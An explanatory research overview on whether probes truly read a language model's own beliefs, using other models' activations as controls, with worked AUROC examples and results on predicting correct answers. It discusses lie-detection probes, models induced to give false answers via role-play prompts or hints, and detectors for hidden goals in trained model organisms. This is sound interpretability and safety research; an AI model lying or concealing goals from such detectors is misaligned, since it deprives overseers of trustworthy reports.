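# Using other models as controls when a probe claims to read a model's own beliefs

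## What a probe is and what it means to say it reads a belief

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. The label might be whether a word is a noun, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is about to refuse a question. Researchers have used probes for about a decade to study what language models encode. More recently they have built probes for safety work, and for some of these they make the stronger claim that the probe shows what the model itself believes, for example that it is lying, that someone is testing it, or that it has a hidden goal. One way to check the stronger claim is to train the same kind of probe on the numbers a different language model computes for the same text, and see whether it predicts the same labels.

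A lie-detection experiment shows why anyone would want such a check. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*) asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, factual yes/no questions under two kinds of system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation). The model answered correctly when prompted as "a helpful assistant", but gave the character's false answer when prompted as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters. The experimenters counted those false answers as lies because they contradicted the model's default answers. Their best probe separated lies from honest answers with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

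A probe on a model that never told the lies would very likely have separated them from the honest answers just as well. Every lie followed a system prompt that named an odd character and every honest answer followed the ordinary prompt, so, as von Klinski and colleagues point out, the prompt alone reveals the label. Any model that read the transcript would have had that information. When the team put both kinds of answer under the same character prompt, their probe still scored 0.976, while several older probes collapsed. But a probe on another model might still do as well, because the experimenters had kept only questions that the default assistant gets right. The lies are therefore exactly the false answers, and a different model that knows the Earth is round could in principle sort those too.

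### Activations, layers and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each list. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines the probabilities for the next token. The lists produced along the way are called the model's activations. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, has 28 layers and lists of 2,048 numbers, so each token has 29 lists, counting the input. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tried to predict what kind of answer the model would give from these lists at the last token of the question, before it had written any of the answer.

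Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(\alpha + \beta \cdot a)$$

Here *a* is the list of activations, β the list of weights, α a constant, and σ the logistic function, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. Training means choosing α and β so that *p* is high for examples with one label and low for examples with the other. Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used a typical procedure in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*. They fitted one probe per layer on 80% of their labelled questions, with a penalty on large weights, tested each probe on the remaining 20%, and kept the layer that did best. Keeping the best layer makes a probe look slightly better than it is. Kazei notes that the best of 29 layers will tend to score slightly higher than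 the best of four simpler predictors even when the activations carry no extra signal, and so treats margins of a couple of percentage points as uninformative.

The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers at 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a lie with an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in five (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the classes well but ranks the negatives above the positives.

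Unlike plain accuracy, AUROC needs no cut-off and does not depend on how common lies are. For example, when Kazei compared refusals with wrong answers on Qwen3-1.7B, a rule that always predicted "wrong" had an accuracy of 73.2%.

### Information, representation and belief

Papers on probes often slide between three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the activations contain information that predicts the label. A good score on fresh examples establishes this much, but it is less of a discovery than it sounds. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that activations cannot hold more information about a label than the sentence that produced them:

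$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

T is the label, R the activations, S the sentence, and *I* the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, the activations and the sentence contain the same amount of information about the label.

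The model's processing does change how easy the information is to extract. Working out from raw text whether "the city of Istanbul is not in Ghana" is true requires knowledge of geography and grammar, but a weighted sum of the activations at the right layer may be enough. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the presence of information, its availability to a linear probe, and the complexity of the decoder needed to extract it. A linear probe's score is evidence about availability. Other language models also process text and may make the same information just as available.

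A stronger claim is that the model represents the property in question, rather than another property that happened to accompany it in the training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by giving the model a sum such as 7 + 6 and telling it to answer in square brackets. They then compared the right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes they tried ranked the wrong answers in square brackets above the right answers in parentheses, and most did so almost always. The exception tended to score truth and falsehood backwards elsewhere. These probes had learned from real information in the activations, but much of that information concerned following instructions.

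Saying that a model represents a state also suggests that the model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard test for this, which goes back to Elazar and colleagues. Researchers delete the direction that the probe found and measure how far the model's performance falls. They can also push the activations along that direction. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) did this for properties such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. They compared the effect with that of equal-sized pushes along a random direction and along a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

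A direction may have a large effect without representing what its discoverer hoped. Kazei found one that makes Qwen3-1.7B always open its answer like a refusal when it would otherwise have made something up. Only about a third of these openings led to actual refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations produced refusals at the same rate, and steering in the opposite direction left originally correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the answer begins, not the knowledge behind it.

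The strongest claim is that the model itself believes or knows the thing. This goes beyond representation, because a model can represent a belief it does not hold. A model processing a detective novel may well encode that the butler is lying. If a probe finds a state for "the speaker is lying" while a model writes its own answer, that state could also be a judgement about a speaker in a text, which any attentive reader could form.

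In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the fullest account of what more it would take for a representation to count as a belief. They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The readings should mostly be true on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. This cannot suffice alone, since being true coincides, on any usable set of test questions, with being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners think.
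- **Coherence.** Rephrasing a sentence should not change the reading, negating it should reverse the reading, and the method should carry over to combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein add this partly for practical reasons, because the point of reading beliefs is to read them where nobody knows the answer in advance.
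- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. If an experimenter pushes the state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, a model that relies on it should start to give worse advice about rain.

Published probes have failed these conditions in simple ways. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a well-known truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell, whose data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probe had seen some negations in training. The probe had therefore not found a state that reverses when a sentence is negated.

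Kaiser and Enderby tried to meet the conditions in a study of whether models that deny being sentient believe their own denials. To separate belief from output, they added training examples in which the system prompt ordered the model to say "Yes", or to say "No", regardless of the truth. They found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful, and judge that their probes satisfy accuracy and use and partly satisfy coherence. Their evidence for use looks weak. They cite the main probe's readings, which do not change when the model is told to answer falsely. This shows that the probe is not just predicting the next word, but it is not the test Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind, which is to alter the state and observe the effect on behaviour.

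Researchers must also decide which belief to look for, because language models readily change what they assert with context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls their beliefs far more context-dependent than those of people or animals. Von Klinski and colleagues stipulate that the belief that counts is what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use "belief" only as shorthand for what their probes and behavioural tests measure, and concede that the probes may be tracking how likely a statement is to appear.

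*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful working definition of belief here, because it sorts cases by the source of the evidence. A model counts as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once an incentive to say otherwise is gone, or if the model's training required learning it. When the evidence is in the conversation, a reader can tell from the transcript alone whether a statement is a knowing falsehood. Otherwise, the reader also needs to know something about the model. For example, two models may deny having a certain hidden goal in the same words when only one of them is lying.

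### What the older controls rule out

Researchers worried about reading too much into probes long before they used probes to detect lies, and several controls are common. The simplest is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it still beats chance on fresh examples, something is wrong with the experiment, such as test examples that leaked into training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a more demanding control for probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might carry tag 7 wherever it appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control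 task its selectivity. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the control shows that the more flexible one could have relied much more on memorisation.

Pimentel and colleagues object to this reasoning. They argue that if the aim is to measure the information in the activations, researchers should use the best probe available, however complex, because a weak probe only underestimates that information. They prefer to reduce the activations to the identity of the word and measure how much information is lost. For parts of speech, BERT, a Google model from 2018, gave a higher estimate of the information than a representation of the isolated word in only five of eleven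 languages.

Baselines built on word features apply the same idea, and they matter more for today's probes, which mostly label whole questions or answers. The common one is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives rare words more weight. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) trained a probe on a small Llama model to tell which of ten emotions a short description expressed. The probe reached 63.6%, compared with 54.6% for TF-IDF without the Llama model and 10% for guessing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that word counts do much worse than activations on other tasks, so researchers have to measure the gap each time.

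Kazei goes further than most and uses four such baselines, which draw on the words of the question, its length, the year it mentions, its subject and its expected difficulty. A probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. A probe for whether the model would refuse or make something up had a larger margin, 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Kazei takes such a margin as evidence of "model-internal information".

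The older controls cannot establish that last step. The margin shows that the activations supply information the listed features do not, but not that this information is about Qwen. All 147 of Qwen's refusals came on questions about events after its training data ended. Another language model could detect much about such questions that word counts miss, such as how obscure or recent they are and whether they sound answerable. Shuffled labels and control tasks change what the probe has to learn, and word features replace the activations. One older baseline swaps the network for an untrained one with random weights, but beating it shows only that training the network made a difference. None of these comparisons gives the same text to a second, competent model, so none tests whether it matters whose activations the probe uses.

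## What a second model can and cannot show

A self-probe uses the activations of the target model, the language model whose belief, lie or goal the probe supposedly detects. For comparison, researchers run the text on which the self-probe succeeded through another language model, the reader model, and train a reader probe on that model's activations to predict the original labels. If the two probes do equally well, the self-probe's score is no evidence that it found anything peculiar to the target.

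### The procedure

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used this control to study whether a model's activations reveal that its answer to a question will be right. Their four-step design works as a template.

1. The target answers every question, and the experimenters mark each answer right or wrong. These marks are the labels for both probes.
2. Both models process the same text, and the experimenters record activations at the same point, such as the last token of the question. Models divide text into tokens differently, so this means the same place in the text, which may have a different token number in each model.
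3. The experimenters train a probe on each model's activations, with the same kind of probe, the same training questions and the same choice of layers.
4. They score both probes on the same held-out questions.

The reader's own answers play no part in the training. The reader probe has to predict whether the target will be right from the way a different model processes the question. The quantity of interest is the self-advantage, which Ashuach and colleagues call the "premium gap":

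$$\text{self-advantage} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \max_r \text{AUROC}_r$$

Here *r* runs over the readers that the experimenters tried, so the self-probe has to beat the best of them.

When a probe is meant to detect lies or hidden goals, the text usually includes replies that the target model wrote, so the second model reads a finished transcript. Researchers can run the target on that transcript too, because a model computes essentially the same activations for a text whether it is writing or rereading it. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) replayed a model's exact prompt and answer, and their detectors worked almost identically on the replayed and live activations.

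Both probes also need the same amount of searching, because keeping the best of many layers inflates a score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a bound on this effect for searches that compare the layers of two models. If *M* scores vary by chance around a mean μ with spread σ, the highest of them is on average at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

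where *C* is a constant. The same reasoning applies to probes, so trying 36 layers of one model and six of another would favour the first. Ashuach and colleagues test every fifth layer of each model and report both the average over layers and the best layer. Taking the best of several readers creates a similar bias against the self-probe, since it raises the score to beat.

### Why the reader gets a new probe

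The finished self-probe usually can't be applied directly to the reader. A linear probe has one weight for each activation, so it fits only a model whose activation lists have the same length. The fine-tuned models in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) met that condition, and probes for harmful behaviour and for the models' assessments of themselves worked well when moved between them. But in two models trained independently, the 500th number in one list has no particular relation to the 500th in the other, even if the lists are equally long.

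In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to translate one model's activations into another's, for 42 ordered pairs of models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each layer of one model corresponded best to a band of neighbouring layers in the other, and translations that used only a single layer were markedly worse. The team then used the translations to transfer probes between models. These probes detect wrong answers to trivia questions, and with the best translation method the transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the relative sizes of the two models.

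Such a score is hard to interpret because the information may be missing from the other model's activations, the translation may have lost it, or the other model may encode it along a different direction. Moving a probe can also change the labels. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes on one model to predict whether that model answered correctly, then tested them on whether a second model answered correctly. The average accuracy was 66%, about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common label. Their test measures whether two models encode their own success in the same way. The reader control keeps the target's labels and requires only that a linear probe can recover them from the reader's activations.

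### Public and private features

Ashuach and colleagues describe a model's activations, *h*, as a combination of two parts:

$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}}$$

Public features are features of the text that any model could pick up, such as the subject of a question or the kind of person it mentions. Private features are states of the particular model, such as whether it has retrieved the answer from memory. A self-probe can use the public features and the target's private ones, while a reader probe can use the public features, as the reader encodes them, and the reader's private ones. If the target's private features help to predict the label, and nothing in the reader makes up for them, the self-probe should predict it more accurately than the reader probe.

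Pimentel and colleagues proved that activations cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. If a model always picks its most probable next word, the question completely determines its answer, and anyone with a copy of the model could work out that answer by running it. Information is therefore "private" only in the sense that an observer without the model's weights cannot feasibly recover it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a definition by Song and colleagues, under which a model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. No experiment can try every such process, so a self-advantage is always relative to the readers tested, and a better reader could erase it.

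### Labels set by the text and labels set by the model

How much a tie means depends on the label. The text and geography determine whether "the city of Istanbul is not in Ghana" is true, regardless of which model processes the sentence. Any reader that encodes the geography can in principle match the self-probe, so a tie is expected. An advantage for the self-probe might only mean that the target encodes more geography than the reader.

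A second model is a more informative control when its answers could differ from the target model's, as when Llama gets a question right that Qwen gets wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to build a dataset in which whether an answer counts as a lie depends on the model. They kept a question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten attempts, then gave it a hint towards another letter and counted a switch as deceptive. The transcript with the hint does not show what the model would have answered without it.

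The most useful items for testing a probe that supposedly reads a model's beliefs are those the target model is wrong about. Where the target's beliefs are true, a probe for truth and a probe for the target's beliefs have identical labels. The two can be distinguished where the target has a false belief that the second model does not share.

Labels about a model can still be largely public, as in the role-play experiment by von Klinski and colleagues, where a reader that knew the facts could in principle sort the lies. Singh and colleagues found a more surprising case in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had computed their labels entirely from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The model processed short first-person descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Ji-An and colleagues found the direction along which its activations varied most and sorted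 the sentences into two groups by their position along it. Given some sorted examples, the model could predict the group of a new sentence, which Ji-An and colleagues took as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the sentences' input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it. These probes matched or beat the model, so the choice of words was enough to predict the labels.

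An experimenter can also create a label that is entirely private to the model. Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to the activations of Qwen3-14B, two-thirds of the way through its layers, or subtracted it, choosing between the two at random. Because the choice didn't depend on the text, a reader given only the text could do no better than guess, but a detector with access to the altered model learned to tell the two cases apart. A test like this confirms that the self-probe can find private information when there certainly is some.

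### When two models agree on most questions

Two models of similar ability tend to get the same questions right, and this can make a reader probe look better informed about the target than it is. Suppose a target and a reader each answer 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | Reader right | Reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Target right** | 500 | 100 |
| **Target wrong** | 100 | 300 |

The models agree on 800 of the 1,000 questions, with both right on 500 and both wrong on 300. Suppose the reader probe detects only whether the reader itself will be right. It predicts "right" for the target whenever the reader is right, and "wrong" otherwise. These predictions are correct on all 800 agreements and incorrect on all 200 disagreements, so the probe's accuracy across all 1,000 questions is 80% and its AUROC is about 0.79. On the disagreements alone, its accuracy and AUROC are both 0.

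A self-probe that tracked the target's success, with errors spread evenly over the questions, might also score 80% overall. The two probes would tie on the full test, although one of them has no information about the target beyond what the target shares with the reader. The self-probe would still score 80% on the disagreement subset, the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. Ashuach and colleagues therefore compare probes on that subset.

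They train both probes on all the questions and use the subset only for testing. Training on the subset would defeat its purpose, because the target is right on those questions exactly when the reader is wrong. A reader probe could learn to detect when the reader is right, predict the opposite for the target, and get all 200 questions right.

Real reader probes score above zero on disagreements. A probe that responded only to how hard a question is would score around 50%, if the disagreements are about equally hard for both models. A probe could do better by learning the target's strengths. If the target is good at chemistry and the reader is good at football, a reader probe trained on the target's labels can learn to predict that the target will answer chemistry questions correctly, even ones the reader gets wrong. It would be predicting something specific to the target from public features,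 such as the question's topic.

On the disagreement subset, the reader's private features can push the reader probe below 0.5, so a self-probe that only guesses would score higher. The result is convincing only if the self-probe beats the reader probe and also scores clearly above 0.5.

### Interpreting the result

| Result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The probes tie on the full test | The self-probe's accuracy is no evidence of privileged access | Both models hold the belief; or agreement between the models hides private information |
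| They also tie on the disagreement subset, with a narrow confidence interval | These probes find no appreciable private information about the label | Private information in other layers, or in a form that these probes miss |
| The self-probe wins | The target's activations carry useful information that the tested readers lack | The information concerns confidence or familiar text, and not belief |
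| The reader probe wins | The reader's activations make the label easier to predict | The target also has private information, which the stronger reader outweighs |
| Both score about 0.5 | Neither probe has found the label | A better probe, layer or position would find it |

A tie removes one argument that the probe reads the target's belief, but it does not show that the target lacks the belief. Two people can both know that Paris is the capital of France, even though either one's knowledge predicts the other's answer. Other evidence for the belief still counts, such as a steering experiment that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use.

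Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, studied the written reasoning of five models on mathematics problems. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the correct answer without it, and trained probes on each model's activations to separate important steps from removable ones. These self-probes were right at least 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The team then passed each model's reasoning through the other models and trained reader probes on those models' activations. For every pair of models, the reader probe was about as accurate as the self-probe, and the two mostly classified individual steps the same way. Nikankin and colleagues take this to mean that importance is "a more universal concept" that different models encode alike.

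The tie fits their interpretation, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that any competent reader of a mathematical argument can tell which steps matter. Either way, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that a model has special knowledge of its own reasoning. Among their other baselines, word counts, sentence embeddings and a small language model trained on the text all did worse than the self-probe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the steps from the text without labelled examples, was right at most 60% of the time. Someone who had run only those comparisons could easily have concluded that the information was private to the model.

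A self-advantage is more interesting than a tie, but the private information behind it may have little to do with belief. It may instead reflect confidence. A model's activations determine how strongly it prefers its answer, so if that preference tends to be weaker when the model lies, a probe can use the difference to detect lies. Oldfield and colleagues found that the margin by which a model preferred its answer was almost enough by itself to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed that answer. The advantage may also come from familiarity, since a model can usually predict its own writing better than it can predict human writing. If the lies in a dataset are the target's own words and the honest statements come from people, a self-probe may only have learned to recognise the target's style, which would be harder for a reader to do.

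Singh and colleagues regard privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection, because a state can vary along with another state without being about it. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large would detect tampering quite reliably, without anything one would call self-examination. For belief, privileged access is not even necessary, because many beliefs are common knowledge.

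If the reader probe wins, the reader may just be the better model. Ashuach and colleagues often found that their best reader was Google's Gemma 2 9B, and they offer two explanations. The first is that Gemma may encode question difficulty better than the targets do, and the targets may have no private information about their own success. The second is that the targets may have some, but Gemma's strong encoding of public features, combined with its private signals of its own success, outweighs that information as long as the models mostly agree. Only a test on questions where the models disagree can separate the two explanations.

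### Why a tie needs a confidence interval

Researchers often report a tie when the difference between two probes is not statistically significant, but with few test items even a large advantage can be non-significant. Suppose a self-probe is right on 780 of 1,000 questions and a reader probe on 770. Only the self-probe is right on 60 questions, and only the reader probe is right on 50. The self-probe's advantage is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.1 to +3.1 points, so an advantage of more than about three points is unlikely.

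If the test had only 200 questions and the same proportions, only the self-probe would be right on 12 questions and only the reader probe on 10. The difference would again be one percentage point, but the interval would run from −3.6 to +5.6. Neither result is significant, but the smaller test's interval includes an advantage nearly twice as large. Disagreement subsets are often this small, and the smallest one in Ashuach and colleagues has 142 questions.

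A sounder method is to decide beforehand how large an advantage would matter, say five points, and to report a tie only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. Only the larger test meets this standard. For AUROC, whose interval is harder to calculate, researchers can draw many random samples of the test questions with replacement, score both probes on each sample, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Using the same samples for both probes matters because they tend to do poorly on the same questions.

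### Which model to use as the reader

The usual choice is a peer, a model of similar size and ability to the target. It understands the text about as well as the target does, so a self-advantage is unlikely to come from the reader understanding less. But peers often agree with the target, which makes ties on the full test hard to interpret. Peers from the same family may even share the target's unusual errors, because they learned from similar data. Three of the five models in the study by Nikankin and colleagues are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further. The study's result does not depend on this shared origin, since reader probes also did well between those models and the two from other developers.

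A stronger second model is a harder test because it should encode more of the public features. If the self-probe still outperforms it, that is better evidence of private information. Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B to their three smaller models for this reason. The result is less informative when the stronger model's probe does better, because one would expect that anyway.

A smaller model, unlike a larger one, is more informative as a control when it matches the target than when it does worse. If it predicts the label as well as the target does, the label takes little ability to predict, and a claim of privileged access looks weak. A worse result may only mean that the small model failed to understand the text.

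An untrained reader has the target's architecture but random weights. Its activations still depend on the text's tokens and their order, and a probe can use that information. In the experiment by Nikankin and colleagues, the untrained readers scored above chance but below the trained ones.

Researchers often test detectors of hidden goals on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known goal. The same model before that training is a more useful control for these tests, because it has the same architecture and vocabulary and nearly the same general knowledge. If a self-probe on the model organism outperforms a probe on the earlier model when both models are given identical text, the difference comes from something the extra training added, though this may be a new writing style as well as a goal.

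An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers that summarises its meaning, mainly for use in search. It does not answer questions, so it avoids the most obvious source of confusion with peers, which is that their answers may agree with the target's. But developers don't train embedding models to recall facts or solve problems, so one may miss public features that a peer would pick up. Using a peer and an embedding model together is more informative than using either alone.

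### Why a reader might be expected to succeed

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the most influential argument that different models should have similar activations. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, and gives three reasons. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its inputs than a model that does few. Larger models are more likely to find the best available representation. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

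Huh and colleagues measure how similar two models are by finding each dataset item's nearest neighbours in each model's activations and counting how many neighbours the models share. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. Better language models were also more similar to vision models when the language models processed captions and the vision models processed the matching pictures. But this similarity reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the models shared about a sixth of each item's neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

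Later work by Gröger and colleagues narrowed the claim. They showed that several popular similarity measures give inflated scores when the lists of activations are long compared with the number of items, even for models that have nothing in common. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates the scores further. To correct for both, they shuffled one model's items so that they no longer matched the other's, repeated the search, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare all the items at once. The overlap in each item's nearest neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not converge.

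You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixes up the scale being examined (close neighbours or the whole dataset) with what is being compared (which items are related or how far apart they are). They join all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and count the links that two models share. This measure covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances, and it shows convergence after the correction. The more strictly they require distances to match, the weaker the convergence becomes. The question remains unsettled, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) counts four studies that apply different criteria to the same models and reach conflicting conclusions.

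A reader probe only needs to find some direction in the reader's activations that predicts the label. Two models can each have such a direction even if they arrange their activations quite differently. It helps a great deal if the same statements are near each other in both models. For example, if both models place true statements about cities near other true statements about cities, a probe on either model can learn to separate them from false ones.

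Similar activations don't guarantee similar answers. Usama and Chang compared language models from eight families on 800 problems, using a similarity score called CKA that runs from 0 to 1. Average similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first predict whether the model would be right, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. In the middle layers, pairs of models were slightly more similar on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same one (0.906). The high scores are somewhat suspect, because Gröger and colleagues found CKA and other similarity measures to be inflated, and untrained models scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). Inflation would not easily explain the sharp drop between early and late layers. If the drop is real, a reader is most likely to match the target in early layers, and a study limited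 to those layers could miss a self-advantage.

Treating convergence as proof of a shared concept also faces a philosophical objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based measures are subject to the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to cats and also to small dogs in bad light, these responses do not settle whether it represents "cat" or "cat or small dog". Similarly, a self-probe and a reader probe for lies may perform equally well because both models represent lying, or because both represent something that correlated with lying in the training examples.

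Huh and colleagues accept that two models cannot converge on the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. Most large language models were trained on much the same evidence about geography, so readers should do well on geographical facts. But if a developer trains a goal into one model, no other model has had that training, and a reader can detect the goal only through the traces it leaves in the text.

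## Predicting right and wrong answers from another model's activations

Whether a model will answer a question correctly is a convenient label for the reader control. Two models can get different questions right, an answer key determines the label, and experimenters can easily collect thousands of examples. A model's activations are also likely to contain private information about this label, because they might encode whether the model has recalled an answer before it writes one.

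Ashuach and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their targets were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and each also served as a reader for the other two. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, served only as a reader. Three datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) contain factual questions, and two (MATH and GSM1K) contain mathematics problems. The team left out the documents that HotpotQA normally supplies, so the models had to answer from memory. They counted a factual answer as right if it contained any accepted form of the correct name.

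The probes used activations from the last token of the question, before the target had started its answer. This makes the test cleaner. If the answer were included and the reader encoded the capital of Australia, a probe could classify "Sydney" as wrong without any information about the model that wrote it.

### A tie on the full test

Across all the questions, the self-probes had little or no advantage. On the three factual datasets, the self-probe's AUROC minus the best reader probe's was between −0.012 and +0.002 for Llama's answers and between −0.010 and −0.005 for Qwen's. Gemma's self-probe beat the best reader probe by 0.017 to 0.021. But Gemma's activations gave the best predictions in seven of the nine factual comparisons, including some for other models' answers, so Ashuach and colleagues attributed its lead to better representations in general. In mathematics, no self-probe beat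 the best reader probe.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a similar result by fine-tuning whole language models instead of training probes. Each model learned from about 10,000 questions to say whether a named model would answer correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. In the comparison closest to that of Ashuach and colleagues, the predictor saw only the question. These are the AUROCs for two large models predicting themselves and each other:

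| Predictor | Qwen2.5-72B's answers | Llama3-70B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| **Llama3-70B** | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Xiao and colleagues stress the accuracies, which were nearly equal. For example, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2%. Those figures show little, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have done as well.

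The AUROCs are more informative. Qwen was the better predictor of both models, but its lead was larger on its own answers. Averaging over the two targets cancels differences in general ability and gives 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for prediction by the other model. The same calculation for a smaller Qwen and a smaller Llama gives 0.729 and 0.720. With about 3,500 test questions, gaps of this size could easily be noise. The results therefore rule out a large self-advantage but not one of 0.01 or 0.02.

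When the predictors also saw the target's answer, Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting whether Llama was right (0.875 against 0.788). Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which helps it check answers. They also found that, without fine-tuning, models were not consistently better than other models at predicting their own success. Among five smaller models, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model's success, including its own.

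Xiao and colleagues also trained one shared predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's success better than a predictor trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record (0.867 against 0.835), though it had also seen eight times as many examples. For Phi-3-mini, it beat a predictor trained on that model's own record (0.876 against 0.853), even though its training included no records from Phi-3-mini. Some of this comes from checking answers, but the shared predictor was also about two percentage points more accurate when it saw only the question. They take this as a sign that different models tend to get the same questions right.

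### The questions on which models disagree

Such agreement can hide private information. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 83% of HotpotQA questions, 82% of GSM1K, 80% of TriviaQA, 77% of Mintaka and 72% of MATH. As in the earlier example with 1,000 questions, a reader probe can do well on such data by detecting whether its own model answered correctly.

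The team therefore rescored the probes on the disagreement subset without retraining them, because a retrained reader probe could have learned to predict the opposite of its own model's result. The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus the best reader probe's, averaged over layers.

| Questions | Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | Gemma | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
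| **All** | Llama | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| **All** | Qwen | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| **Disagreements** | Gemma | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
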